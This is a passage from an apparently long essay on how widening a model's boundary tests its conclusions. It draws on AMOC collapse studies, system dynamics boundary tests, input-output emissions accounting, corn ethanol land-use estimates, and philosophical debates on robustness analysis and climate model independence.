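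The collapse began only when the extra fresh water had reached about 0.53 Sv, some sixty times the rate at which the Greenland ice sheet is now losing mass. A known error may make the model's circulation too stable, which would weaken sceptics' argument from this figure that the threshold is far away. At the start of the run, the circulation removed salt from the Atlantic on balance, whereas observations indicate that the real one brings salt in. When the circulation brings salt in, a slowdown reduces the supply and so reinforces itself. In the model, a slowdown would at first leave more salt in the Atlantic, which tends to correct the slowdown. Van Westen and colleagues note that CMIP6 models commonly have the same error.

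They also found a possible warning sign in the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across 34° south, which reached a minimum about 25 years before the collapse. Because reconstructions of the real ocean show this amount falling, they concluded that the present circulation is "on route to tipping".

Other researchers have looked for warnings in the flow's fluctuations, which should become larger and slower as a threshold approaches. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, detected such signals in a coupled model up to 250 years before collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Direct measurements of the real circulation began in 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used the longer record of sea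 surface temperatures and estimated that a collapse would come around the middle of this century. Their estimate depends on those temperatures being a reliable measure of the flow, which is disputed.

### Thirty-four models without a collapse

Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, examined the AMOC in 34 CMIP6 models and found that it weakened in all of them but never stopped. Their experiments differ from van Westen's in almost every respect:

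| | Van Westen and colleagues | Baker and colleagues, carbon dioxide | Baker and colleagues, fresh water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 34 | 7 |
| Disturbance | Fresh water rising slowly to 0.66 Sv | Carbon dioxide quadrupled at once | 0.3 Sv of fresh water at once |
| When they measured the result | Throughout 2,200 years | After about 90 years | After about 90 years |
| Loss of strength | All of it | 20 to 81 per cent | 50 to 80 per cent |

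These results are compatible. Van Westen's simulation reached 0.3 Sv of fresh water in model year 1,000, and the circulation kept running for another 750 years. (The water did enter the ocean farther south than in Baker's experiments.)

Baker and colleagues' more important contribution is an explanation that depends on parts of the ocean missing from Stommel's box model. Strong westerly winds around Antarctica pull deep water up to the surface. Since the ocean's volume cannot change, an equal amount of water must sink in the Atlantic or the Pacific. The AMOC can therefore stop only if enough water begins to sink in the Pacific. Sinking did begin there in 91 per cent of the models after carbon dioxide quadrupled, but it averaged only 4.9 Sv, too little to replace the sinking in the Atlantic. This explanation makes the evidence stronger than agreement among 34 models alone would, because the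 models share many methods and could share errors, but all must conserve volume.

The winds seem likely to persist. Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Evolving Southern Ocean overturning in warming climates*, found that the overturning around Antarctica intensifies under high emissions. The argument is weaker for the Pacific. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if the models underestimate the chance of strong sinking there, they may also underestimate the risk of an Atlantic collapse, which Baker told Scientific American is unlikely but not impossible.

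In *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* (2025), Rahmstorf objected that only the vocabulary had changed, since earlier studies had used the same models, and often the same runs, and called the outcome a collapse. Oceanographers have known since the 1990s that wind maintains part of the circulation. Stommel's threshold applies to the other part, which is driven by density differences. Rahmstorf argued that if that part stops, the effects on climate are the same as in the earlier studies, even if a weak, shallow flow remains.

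The definition of collapse matters. Baker and colleagues first define a collapse of the Atlantic circulation as a flow that falls to zero or reverses, and no model met that condition. But a loss of 81 per cent would reduce today's flow from 17 Sv to about 3. In a correction two months later, they specified that their conclusion about this century defines a collapse as a fall below 6 Sv, so a flow of 3 Sv would count. Their forecast can still be right, because quadrupling carbon dioxide at once is much harsher than anything likely this century. However, all 34 models, including those in which the Atlantic lost most of its circulation, would satisfy a safety specification that only required the flow to stay above zero.

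### Fresh water or warm air

*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams et al., 2026) reports on a June 2026 meeting where 61 specialists tried to work out what they agreed on. They broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms and that statistical warning signals are not yet fit for use on the real ocean. They also thought the evidence for total collapses in the distant past was less robust than it had once seemed. They considered it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state, as in Stommel's model, but disagreed about whether realistic warming could push it from one to another.

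The report also questions the experiment that most of this research relies on. Modellers have added winds, basins, ice and an atmosphere to Stommel's 1961 box model, but most still test the circulation as he did, by adding fresh water. In a warming world, a more likely trigger may be that warmer air stops the northern ocean from losing heat, so the surface water never becomes dense enough to sink. The report therefore recommends looking for thresholds by raising carbon dioxide, and considers the fresh-water experiments probably insufficient to settle what will happen.

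Adding more of the system can also make a model less useful. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, published in February 2026, uses a detailed ocean-only model with winds fixed in advance, so the winds can't respond to a weaker AMOC. A version that also simulates the atmosphere puts the Gulf Stream too far north even under pre-industrial conditions, so the researchers judged it of little use for their question.

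SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), a Utrecht University release, presents the newest proposal, which is that the AMOC may have no fixed temperature at which it collapses and that its survival could depend on how fast the Earth warms. Van Westen's experiment could not have tested this because the team raised the fresh water as slowly as was practical, to keep the ocean close to balance at every step. Such a run can locate a dangerous amount of fresh water but not a dangerous rate of change.

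## Moving the boundary in policy models and life-cycle accounts

Climate scientists mostly ask how a number changes when they add a process to a model. People who use models to recommend policies can ask a more direct question: whether their recommendation would stay the same if the model covered more of the world. System dynamics has had a formal version of this test since 1980. Life-cycle accounting, which adds up the emissions from making and using a product, is a useful comparison because analysts can prove that the total converges as they widen the boundary in one particular way.

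### Three tests of a model's boundary

Jay Forrester founded system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its models consist of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity, such as the water in a bath, and a flow adds to it or drains it. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows. For example, a growing herd eats the grass it needs to keep growing. A variable is endogenous if the model calculates it and exogenous if the modellers supply its values. The model's boundary separates what it calculates from what it takes as given or leaves out.

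In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge published 17 tests for building confidence in such models. Balderstone, in *Increasing User Confidence in System Dynamics Models*, counts five tests of structure, eight of behaviour and four of policy implications. Each group includes a test of "boundary adequacy". Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, words these as questions, which come to this:

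- **Structure:** Does the model calculate the things that matter most to the problem?
- **Behaviour:** Would the model behave differently if modellers added or altered structure to represent a plausible alternative theory?
- **Policy:** Would the same additions or alterations change what the model recommends?

In a later textbook, Sterman asks simply whether the recommendations change when the boundary is extended, according to Zagonel and Corbet's *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*. The older wording helps modellers more in choosing what to add, since they can start with a rival theory that somebody already holds. But it gives them no reason to add an influence that nobody has a theory about.

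In practice the policy test has five steps:

1. State the goal and use the model to find the policy that best meets it.
2. Choose something outside the boundary that might change this choice.
3. Add it to the model, with its links to the existing variables.
4. Search for the best policy again, with the same goal.
5. Compare the two policies.

The dam engineers kept their controller and checked whether it still met the limit. Here the modeller searches again for the best policy, which can lead to a different conclusion. A policy may remain the best available even though its results become much worse, or it may no longer be the best but still be good enough.

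Checking a model against history cannot replace this test. Sterman calls historical fit a weak test, citing a model of energy and the American economy. The model fixed the share of primary energy that reached users after conversion and distribution losses at 80 per cent. The actual share fell from 88 per cent in 1950 to 70 per cent in 1977, so the model's figures for net energy use drifted away from the record. Sterman considered this harmless because it would not affect how policies compared with one another. That may be right, but the historical record cannot confirm it. Modellers would have to let the losses change within the model and compare the policies again.

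### Irrigation above a wildlife refuge

Turner's *Model laboratories* applies the policy test to a model built for teaching. A river flows at a steady 100 cubic feet per second. Farmers divert some of the water, and a wildlife refuge downstream depends on the rest. Crops use half of the diverted water, and the other half drains back to the river. If farmers divert 30 cubic feet per second, the refuge receives 70 + 15 = 85 cubic feet per second.

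The newer version of the model adds three feedbacks. Higher profits lead farmers to plant more, more planting leads them to divert more water, and a fall in animal numbers leads conservationists to press for smaller diversions. These feedbacks matter when engineers make irrigation perfectly efficient. The refuge then gets less water, though someone looking only at the farm might expect it to get more. No water drains back, so a diversion of 30 leaves the refuge with only 70. Farmers also earn more, plant more and divert more. Crop production rises by 400 per cent, and the refuge loses all its animals by the sixth year.

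For the policy test, Turner's goal was a stable animal population alongside profitable farming. Turner adjusted the diversion by hand until the model met this goal, then added a reservoir that stores water outside the growing season and repeated the search:

| | Without a reservoir | With a reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended diversion | 25% of the river | 25% of the river |
| Animals at the end | 15 | About 20 |
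| Present value of irrigation | Over $200,000 | Over $800,000 |

The recommended diversion did not change, yet Turner concludes that the larger model would lead to "significantly different management recommendations". Both readings are defensible, because the advice to divert a quarter of the river survived, but the full set of recommended actions now includes building a reservoir. Turner also ran a behaviour test with the reservoir and a 30 per cent diversion. The animals did better but followed the same general pattern over time, which Turner took as support for the original boundary. Modellers can get a clear verdict by writing down beforehand what would count as a different recommendation.

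The reservoir is also an unusual addition because it is an option that policymakers would have to choose and somebody would have to build, whereas an omitted variable already affects the outcome or will do so without their choosing it. Turner then supposes that the authorities reject the reservoir because it would displace rural communities, cut off fish habitat or lead to expensive litigation. The enlarged model includes none of these concerns, and any of them could overturn the conclusion drawn from it.

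In a separate experiment, Turner replaced the steady river with one that varied at random between 0 and 125 cubic feet per second. Crop production declined and irrigation never paid for itself. Lower average flow was also a cause, because the upper limit was so close to the intended average of 100 that the actual average must have been well below it. The reservoir test had assumed a steady river, although storage is most valuable when a river is unreliable. As with clouds and water vapour in the climate calculation, a modeller who adds two things separately can miss their combined effect.

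### How often modellers extend the boundary

The little direct evidence on how often modellers carry out the policy test suggests that it is uncommon. Wakeland and Hoarfrost (2005), in *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, applied the full set of recommended tests to a published model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury. They meant to perform each test "as fully as possible, without regard for the time required".

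By their estimates, the whole exercise took roughly 95 hours. Sensitivity analysis, in which they varied the parameters one at a time, took 37 of these, produced few insights and led to no changes in the model. The boundary test took about two hours. They reviewed the original decisions about what to calculate, what to take as given and what to exclude, and judged them appropriate. Although they had set out to be thorough, they report adding nothing to the model to test a wider boundary. This is only one model, and they call their method highly subjective.

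Experts in the field have similar impressions. Wakeland and Hoarfrost quote Sterman's remark that "many important tests are simply never done." George Richardson, another leading figure, told Zagonel and Corbet he worried that the list of 17 was so daunting that many people might never use any of it. The boundary test's difficulty probably discourages modellers too. Turner lists the skill it requires as an obstacle even for advanced modellers.

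### Adding up a supply chain

To find the emissions from making a car, life-cycle analysts have to include the factory, its suppliers, the suppliers' suppliers and so on. In the traditional method, process analysis, they collect data on one process after another and set the boundary where the remaining processes seem too small to matter. Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, lets them calculate emissions from the whole supply chain at once.

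Let *A* be a table, or matrix, of purchases between industries. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the value of product *i* that industry *j* buys to make one pound's worth of its own product. Let *y* be the list of goods that final customers buy. Industries have to make *y* itself, the inputs for it (*Ay*), the inputs for those inputs (*A*²*y*), and so on. Their total output is

*x* = (*I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …)*y* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*

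Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *y* unchanged. Multiplying each industry's output by its emissions per pound and adding the results gives the total emissions.

To see why the infinite sum has a finite answer, multiply its first *n* terms by *I* − *A*. Everything cancels except *I* − *A*ⁿ. The sum therefore converges if *A*ⁿ shrinks to zero as *n* grows. This happens if every industry spends less than a pound on inputs for each pound of output, because the rest goes on things like wages and profits. If no industry spends more than a share *c* on inputs, total spending in each tier of the supply chain is at most *c* times the spending in the tier before. (The exact condition is that every eigenvalue of *A* has a size below 1.)

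In the simplest case, each tier emits 0.4 times as much as the tier before. After *n* tiers, the share still missing is 0.4ⁿ:

| Tiers counted | Share of total emissions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93.6% |
| 4 | 97.4% |

If the ratio were 0.7, four tiers would capture only 76 per cent.

Real supply chains are less regular. Suppose a manufacturer spends half its revenue on parts, the parts makers spend half of theirs on metal, and the metal producers spend a fifth of theirs on more metal. Emissions per pound of output are 0.1 kg for the manufacturer, 0.2 kg for the parts makers and 4 kg for the metal producers. For each pound a customer spends, successive tiers emit 0.1, 0.1, 1, 0.2, 0.04 kg and so on, for a total of 1.45 kg. An analyst who stopped after two small tiers would count only 14 per cent of the emissions.

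However, the same analyst could use the table of purchases to limit what was missing. No industry here spends more than half its revenue on inputs, and none emits more than 4 kg per pound. The remaining tiers can therefore emit at most 4 × (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 2 kg, and the true figure is 1.25. This limit comes from knowing *A*, and the first two results alone could not have supplied it. (Other fields have a few cases in which modellers can bound the remainder in a similar way.)

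### What ordinary accounts cut off

In 2000 Manfred Lenzen examined truncation error, his term for what process analyses miss by stopping early. It varied with the product but could be around half the total. Input-output tables also have errors, partly because they average over whole industries and so may assign special steel and ordinary steel the same emissions per pound. Lenzen simulated these errors and found that they were often smaller than the truncation error, even when the process analysis followed suppliers to the third order.

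Many analysts now combine the methods, using detailed data for the most important processes and input-output tables for the rest. Yi Yang, Reinout Heijungs and Miguel Brandão argued in 2017 that this does not always improve accuracy, because the averages in the table can introduce a larger error than the truncation error they remove. Their warning is fair for particular studies, but both sides can estimate the size of the error they are arguing about, and they know that the sum converges.

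### Corn ethanol and the land it displaces

Before 2008, most life-cycle accounts found that ethanol from American corn produced somewhat lower emissions than gasoline. They counted emissions from fertiliser, farm machinery and distillery fuel. They also credited ethanol with the carbon that corn absorbs as it grows, which offsets much of the carbon released when the ethanol burns.

Timothy Searchinger and colleagues added the land that farmers clear elsewhere. When distilleries buy corn that people or animals would have eaten, grain prices rise. Farmers around the world respond by ploughing up forest and grassland, which releases carbon from the plants and the soil. The team's 2008 paper in *Science* gives these figures, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel:

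| | Gasoline | Ethanol, without land clearing | Ethanol, with land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the raw material | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Refining | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Burning the fuel | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Carbon absorbed by the crop | 0 | −62 | −62 |
| Land clearing | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 92 | 74 | 177 |
| Compared with gasoline | – | −20% | +93% |

The figure of 104 grams per megajoule came from a model of world agriculture. The team assumed an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year, which would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American farmland. In the model, farmers would bring 10.8 million hectares into cultivation to replace it. At an average of 351 tonnes per hectare, clearing this land would release about 3.8 billion tonnes. Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, or about 36 trillion megajoules, that is roughly 106 grams per megajoule,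 close to the published figure. Searchinger and colleagues calculated that ethanol would have to replace gasoline for 167 years to offset the emissions from clearing the land.

### Estimates since 2008

Michael Wang and Zia Haq objected within months that the study had modelled twice as much corn ethanol as the new federal mandate allowed and had not accounted enough for rising crop yields. Critics also pointed out that nobody can observe a hectare being cleared because of ethanol. The estimate is the difference between two model runs, and land clearing has many other causes.

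Some critics thought it unfair to widen the account for ethanol but not for gasoline. Widening both could favour either fuel. Ethanol deserves more credit if it replaces oil from unusually dirty sources, but less if it lowers the price of oil, because people elsewhere will then burn more of it.

Later models gave farmers and consumers more ways to respond to high prices. Thomas Hertel and colleagues (2010) allowed yields to rise and consumption to fall, and obtained about a quarter of Searchinger's figure. The California Air Resources Board, which regulates fuels in that state, adopted one estimate in 2009 and a lower one in 2015. Melissa Scully and colleagues (2021) reviewed recent studies and chose a very low central value. But Tyler Lark and colleagues (2022) estimated what had happened on American farmland after the mandate took effect, and their figure was much higher:

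| Estimate | Land-use emissions, grams per megajoule |
|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 |
| California Air Resources Board, 2009 | 30 |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 |
| California Air Resources Board, 2015 | 19.8 |
| Scully and colleagues, 2021 | 3.9 |
| Lark and colleagues, 2022, US land only | 38.7 |

Lark and colleagues concluded that corn ethanol was probably at least 24 per cent more carbon-intensive than gasoline. Farzad Taheripour and colleagues replied that Lark's team had overestimated both how much new cropland the mandate created and how much carbon that land lost. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency compared five models and found that their estimates of land-use emissions still differed widely.

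Searchinger's land-use estimate of 104 grams has not held up well, but the reversal does not depend on it. In the 2008 account, ethanol's advantage before land use was counted was only 18 grams, so even California's lower land-use figure would have eliminated it. Distilleries have since become more efficient. In Scully's account, ethanol's emissions excluding land use are about 47.5 grams, roughly 45 grams below the gasoline figure in Searchinger's table. Land-use emissions would therefore have to be higher than in 2008 to cancel ethanol's advantage, though Lark's figure for American land alone would offset most of it.

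In 2025, Congress narrowed the boundary by requiring the government to exclude indirect land-use change when it calculates emissions for a clean-fuel tax credit, starting with the 2026 tax year. The credit is larger for fuels with lower calculated emissions, so producers gain from the exclusion regardless of the fuel's actual emissions.

### Two directions of widening

An analyst can extend the ethanol account further up the supply chain or include market responses. Let E(*n*, 0) be the emissions after counting *n* tiers of suppliers, with land use elsewhere held fixed, and let E(*n*, 1) also include emissions from land that farmers clear in response to higher prices. As *n* grows, E(*n*, 0) converges because the input-output series does. The analyst can't infer the difference between E(*n*, 1) and E(*n*, 0) from this convergence, because *A* records purchases, and the farmer who clears the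 land sells nothing to the distillery.

A table for the whole world would not solve this. It can include emissions from clearing land in Brazil, but it assigns them to whoever buys Brazilian crops, and the distillery buys its corn in Iowa. If the first four tiers had captured 97.4 per cent of the emissions from growing corn and making it into ethanol, all the remaining tiers together would add less than 2 grams. Even the 2015 California estimate for land use is more than ten times that. So even when the total is mathematically certain to converge as tiers are added, that convergence is no evidence about what happens when the model is widened in another way, such as by including land-use change.

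The dam engineers had the same problem, without even a guarantee of convergence. To find other directions in which to extend the model, they would have had to ask what else crosses its boundary. Meadows (2015), in *Thinking in Systems*, notes that planning for national parks used to stop at the park's edge, even though nomadic peoples, migrating animals, rivers, acid rain and a changing climate all cross it. Extending the boundary only along the rivers would still leave out the nomads.

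In policy models, it is especially important to consider how people react to the policy. Sterman (2002) argues in *All models are wrong* that there are no side effects, "only effects", and that people use the term for consequences their own mental models left out. In one of Sterman's examples, a road-building programme encourages suburbs to spread and so makes traffic worse. As with the houses on the meadow and the farmland cleared because of ethanol, the policy changed what was worth doing for people outside the model.

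Modellers can't respond by including everything. Meadows warns that systems analysts often draw boundaries too wide, producing diagrams that run to several pages and connect everything with everything. A few additions in different directions will usually test a recommendation better than many additions in the same direction.

The boundary also determines which outcomes count. Nabavi, Daniell and Najafi (2017), in *Boundary matters*, point out that modellers and their clients choose which criteria to use in comparing policies, as well as which processes to model. In 2015 Searchinger and another group of colleagues found that three major models behind American and European biofuel policy relied partly on people eating less to lower the fuels' calculated emissions. When distilleries take grain and farmers do not fully replace it, less land is cleared and the calculated emissions fall. An account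 that counts only greenhouse gases records the drop in food consumption as a benefit of the fuel.

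## When agreement between models is evidence

All three biofuel models relied on people eating less, which someone who saw only that the models agreed could easily have missed. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about when agreement between imperfect models is evidence about the world. They use the term robustness analysis for checking whether several models with different assumptions give the same result. Repeated widening is a special case in which each model contains the one before.

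### Independent lies

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that a faithful model of several interacting species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore had to use models they knew to be partly false, and they could not always tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption, an approach summarized in the paper as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models give similar results, the shared result is a "robust theorem".

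Levins's main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. One model had two kinds of environment, and another had a continuous range. Both left out genetics, so he added a third that tracked a single gene with two variants. All three models supported the claim.

He also gave an example of a fragile theorem, that a species with a higher growth rate has a smaller average population. He could derive it from the standard equation for limited growth,

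d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

where *x* is the population, *r* its growth rate and *K* the number that the environment can support. But subtracting a term *px* for animals lost to predators can reverse the result. If *K* is fixed at 1,000 and *p* is 0.2, the population settles at 600 when *r* is 0.5 and at 800 when *r* is 1. In the terms used for world models, this was a reversal caused by adding one process.

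### Orzack and Sober's objection

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, replied that agreement between models is not evidence in the cases where Levins wanted to use it, because everyone knew those models were false. If every model in a set implies a result *R*, and a biologist knows that at least one of the models is true, then *R* must be true. But if she knows that they are all false, or doesn't know whether any is true, their agreement gives her no evidence about *R*.

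They also questioned what "independent" could mean here. A model with random mating and a model in which like mates with like are not logically independent, because if one is true the other must be false. Levins's models are not statistically independent either. Schupbach explains in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that the models share a biological assumption that may be producing the result, so finding the result in one makes it more likely in the next.

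In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that Orzack and Sober had misread the structure of his argument. He described the aim as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing". Each model combines a common core *C* with a part *V* that varies. If *C* implies *R* when combined with *V*₁, with *V*₂, and so on, then *C* implies *R* whenever any one of these *V*s holds. If the *V*s cover every admissible possibility, *C* implies *R* by itself. Observation has to show whether *C* is true.

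This is a good answer, but it limits what robustness analysis can establish. Agreement shows that a result depends on the core and not on the simplifications, but Orzack and Sober are still right that it can't show that the core is true. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen accepts their argument about direct evidence for *R*, but points out that real models have many other results, and that evidence for those may support *R* indirectly.

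In a nested series, the core *C* is very large. Modellers only add things, so *C* contains every assumption of the first model except that the added things are absent. The first three models of the dam all assumed that people live only where they live today. They differed in whether there was snow and whether the gates could jam, so their agreement was evidence that snow and jamming made little difference if nobody moved. Even for snow, the two *V*s did not cover every possibility, since it might melt faster than the engineers assumed.

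Levins also warned that adding variables can make a model less realistic. A model can realistically represent plants' need for nutrients with one variable. Replacing that variable with zinc and magnesium adds detail but makes the model less realistic, because it now implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium matter less.

In 2010 Jaakko Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni tried to rescue the idea of independence by proposing a condition for two simplifications to count as independent. If *R* is true, deriving it with one simplification must not change the probability of deriving it with the other. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* defends the value of robust results, but accepts that models shown to be robust violate this condition and that their agreement is not enough to establish that *R* is true.

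### An assumption that nobody noticed

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended Levins's idea from models to instruments, experiments and the senses. He thought the methods' chances of failure had to be independent. If they are, the chance that all the methods mislead us shrinks quickly as their number grows. But Wimsatt warned that methods can look independent when they are not.

His example was group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait that helps a group even if it harms the individuals who have it. By the late 1970s, most mathematical models indicated that group selection would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed the models in 1978 and found that they shared several assumptions unfavourable to group selection. One was that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool, which supplies the founders of new groups.

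Suppose, in an invented example, that 90 per cent of the animals are helpful in half the groups and 10 per cent are helpful in the other half. If each new group draws 20 founders at random from a common pool, nearly three-quarters of the new groups will have between 8 and 12 helpful founders. These groups are so similar that selection between them can have little effect. If each new group instead takes all its founders from one old group, it will have about 18 helpful founders or about 2. In Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, selection between groups had large effects.

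The modellers did not need to copy one another to make the same mistake. Wimsatt blamed the habit, common among scientists who explain a system by its parts, of simplifying the system's surroundings more drastically than the system itself. Models in a nested series are even more likely to share a mistake, because the same team often builds them all, as happened at the dam.

### Weisberg's common structure

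In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) thought that Orzack and Sober had described only part of the method. After finding that several models give the same result, the scientist looks for the shared structure that produces it. She then works out what this structure corresponds to in the world and tests what would stop it from producing the result. If she succeeds, she has a robust theorem of the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow".

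Weisberg's example is a law that the mathematician Vito Volterra found while trying to explain fishery statistics from the Adriatic. When fishing declined during the First World War, predators made up a larger share of the fish, and when it resumed their share fell again. (Critics have disputed the statistics.) Volterra's model has *V* prey and *P* predators:

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

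The prey multiply at rate *r*, and the predators die at rate *m*. The number *a* measures how easily predators catch prey, and *b* how efficiently they turn prey into young. Both populations are steady when there are *r*/*a* predators and *m*/(*ab*) prey, which are also the averages over the model's endless cycles. This gives *rb*/*m* predators for each prey animal. Fishing, or a pesticide that kills both species, lowers *r* and raises *m*, so it reduces the proportion of predators.

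Weisberg added a limit *K* on the number of prey, and then a limit *c* on how fast a predator can eat. The next table shows the equilibrium numbers when a pesticide lowers *r* from 1 to 0.8 and raises *m* from 0.5 to 0.7. The other values, also invented, are 0.01 for *a*, 0.1 for *b*, 2,000 for *K* and 20 for *c*.

| Model | Prey and predators, no pesticide | Prey and predators, with pesticide | Predators per 1,000 prey |
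|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's | 500 and 100 | 700 and 80 | Falls from 200 to 114 |
| With a limit on prey | 500 and 75 | 700 and 52 | Falls from 150 to 74 |
| With limits on prey and appetite | 575 and 82 | 862 and 56 | Falls from 142 to 65 |

These models form a nested series, since an infinite *c* turns the third into the second and an infinite *K* turns the second into the first. In *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017), Tim Räz argued that they are not really independent, because all three are special cases of one general model. He proved that pesticide lowers the equilibrium ratio of predators to prey in every version of the general model where the prey's growth rate per head never rises as their numbers rise and each predator eats more when there are more prey.

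This proof is far stronger evidence than the three examples, because it covers infinitely many models at once. It does what Levins hoped a complete set of *V*s would do, and it resembles the proofs about processors in which an attacker can choose every guess. Where modellers can prove a general result, they should prefer it to a longer series of examples. They cannot always prove one, because some models have no common mathematical form. For example, Räz's theorem does not cover the simulations of individual animals in which Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman also found Volterra's result.

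Räz also showed that Weisberg and Reisman's 2008 general statement of the principle was false. They had said that, other things being equal, the principle holds whenever more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. But it can fail if the prey's growth rate per head rises with their numbers, which Räz considers realistic for small populations. None of the three models in the table allows such growth, so their agreement could not have revealed the exception.

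For a safety conclusion, most of the difficulty lies in showing that other things are equal. Weisberg says that before applying a robust theorem to a real case, scientists have to show that the common structure is present and that no other cause interferes with it. An omitted variable may be such a cause. Modellers can instead examine a very varied set of models, but the models in a nested series are very similar. A common structure is easy to find in a nested series because every model contains the first one, but to learn which part of that structure produces the result, modellers have to remove parts, as climate scientists do in mechanism-denial experiments.

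Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that finding agreement between models does not by itself confirm anything. A robust theorem is supported by earlier successes in using the same kind of mathematics to describe the same kind of system. Ecologists have had such successes with equations for predators and prey, and engineers have had them with equations for rivers. Engineers have had much less success with equations for how people respond to an AI system.

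### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, abandons independence altogether. He starts with the botanist Robert Brown, who noticed in 1827 that pollen grains in water kept moving. To test whether the grains' unusual shape was responsible, Brown tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. He then tried minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too, which ruled out any force peculiar to living things. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin cited a long series of such experiments as evidence that the motion came from the molecules of the liquid.

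Many of these experiments were almost identical and could have gone wrong in most of the same ways. They were valuable because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. On Schupbach's account, a new model adds evidence if the favoured explanation leads us to expect the same result again and a rival explanation leads us to expect a different one. The models can otherwise be as similar as we like.

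This suits a nested series much better than the earlier accounts do. Adding snowmelt to the dam model tests the suspicion that the first result depended on leaving out snow. The next table gives invented probabilities for four explanations of the first model's result. It assumes that a model that omits something crucial will always give a different answer once the engineers add it:

| Why the model shows an acceptable risk | First model | After adding snowmelt | After adding jammed gates |
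|---|---|---|---|
| The risk really is acceptable | 60% | 67% | 75% |
| The model left out snow | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| The model left out jamming | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| Every model so far has the same fault | 20% | 22% | 25% |

The engineers are right to have become more confident, but the probability of a shared fault has also risen, from 20 to 25 per cent. The first explanation has remained three times as probable as a shared fault because both predict that the models will go on agreeing. To change that ratio, the engineers have to add something that would give a different result if the shared fault were real, such as people's decisions about where to build.

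Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account works for experiments but fails for many sets of models. Molecules in a liquid can explain why real grains in it move. But a low flood risk at a real dam can explain why a computer model shows a low risk only if we also suppose that the model is adequate for the question, and not merely right by luck. Harris compares this with a bathroom scale, whose reading depends on both a person's weight and whether the scale works.

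The difficulty arises when models make incompatible assumptions, as when two climate models represent clouds by different formulas. If a scientist believes that at most one of the formulas can give the right answer for the right reason, she can't explain the agreement by supposing that both models are adequate. If she believes that the difference between the formulas is irrelevant, she already knew that the second model would agree. Harris argues that being unsure which of these is true doesn't help her, because Schupbach's conditions fail either way.

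That last step is hard to accept, because a scientist who doesn't know whether the cloud formula matters can learn something by changing it. If the result had been different, that would have been a reason to distrust both models. But Harris is right that agreement between models supports a claim about the world only if we have some reason to think the models are adequate, and a nested series doesn't provide one.

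Harris also describes a case in which agreement is persuasive even though most sources are unreliable. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which one. If everybody names the same suspect without colluding, the real witness has named that suspect too. This is Orzack and Sober's favourable case, in which we know that at least one source is right.

### How many climate models are there?

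Climate scientists have tried to measure how independent their models are of one another. Modelling centres often borrow code from each other and build each new model from the last. In 2013 Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman drew a family tree of models by comparing the temperatures and rainfall they simulated. Models from the same centre were close together on the tree, and so were models from different centres that shared code. The CMIP5 models also closely resembled their own predecessors.

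In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared the errors that 24 models made in simulating twentieth-century climate. The more alike these errors are, the less evidence each extra model adds. Pennell and Reichler estimated that the 24 models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. The inclusion of several models from the same centre only partly explained this, because there were similarities across the whole set.

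One common way to calculate such a number uses the correlations between the models' errors. If every pair among *M* models has the same correlation *ρ*, the effective number is

*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*²)

With 24 models and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 7.8. With a thousand models it gives 11.0, and it never exceeds 1/*ρ*², or 11.1, however many models are added. If the purpose is instead to cancel out errors by averaging, the formula has *ρ* in place of *ρ*², and the same 24 models count as only about three independent ones.

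In 2023 Peter Kuma, Frida Bender and Aiden Jönsson traced the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in the third, fifth or sixth phase of CMIP. They found 12 main families, whose members often responded similarly to warming. Weighting the models by family or ancestry removed part of the difference in climate sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6, so some of that difference reflected which families had contributed the most models.

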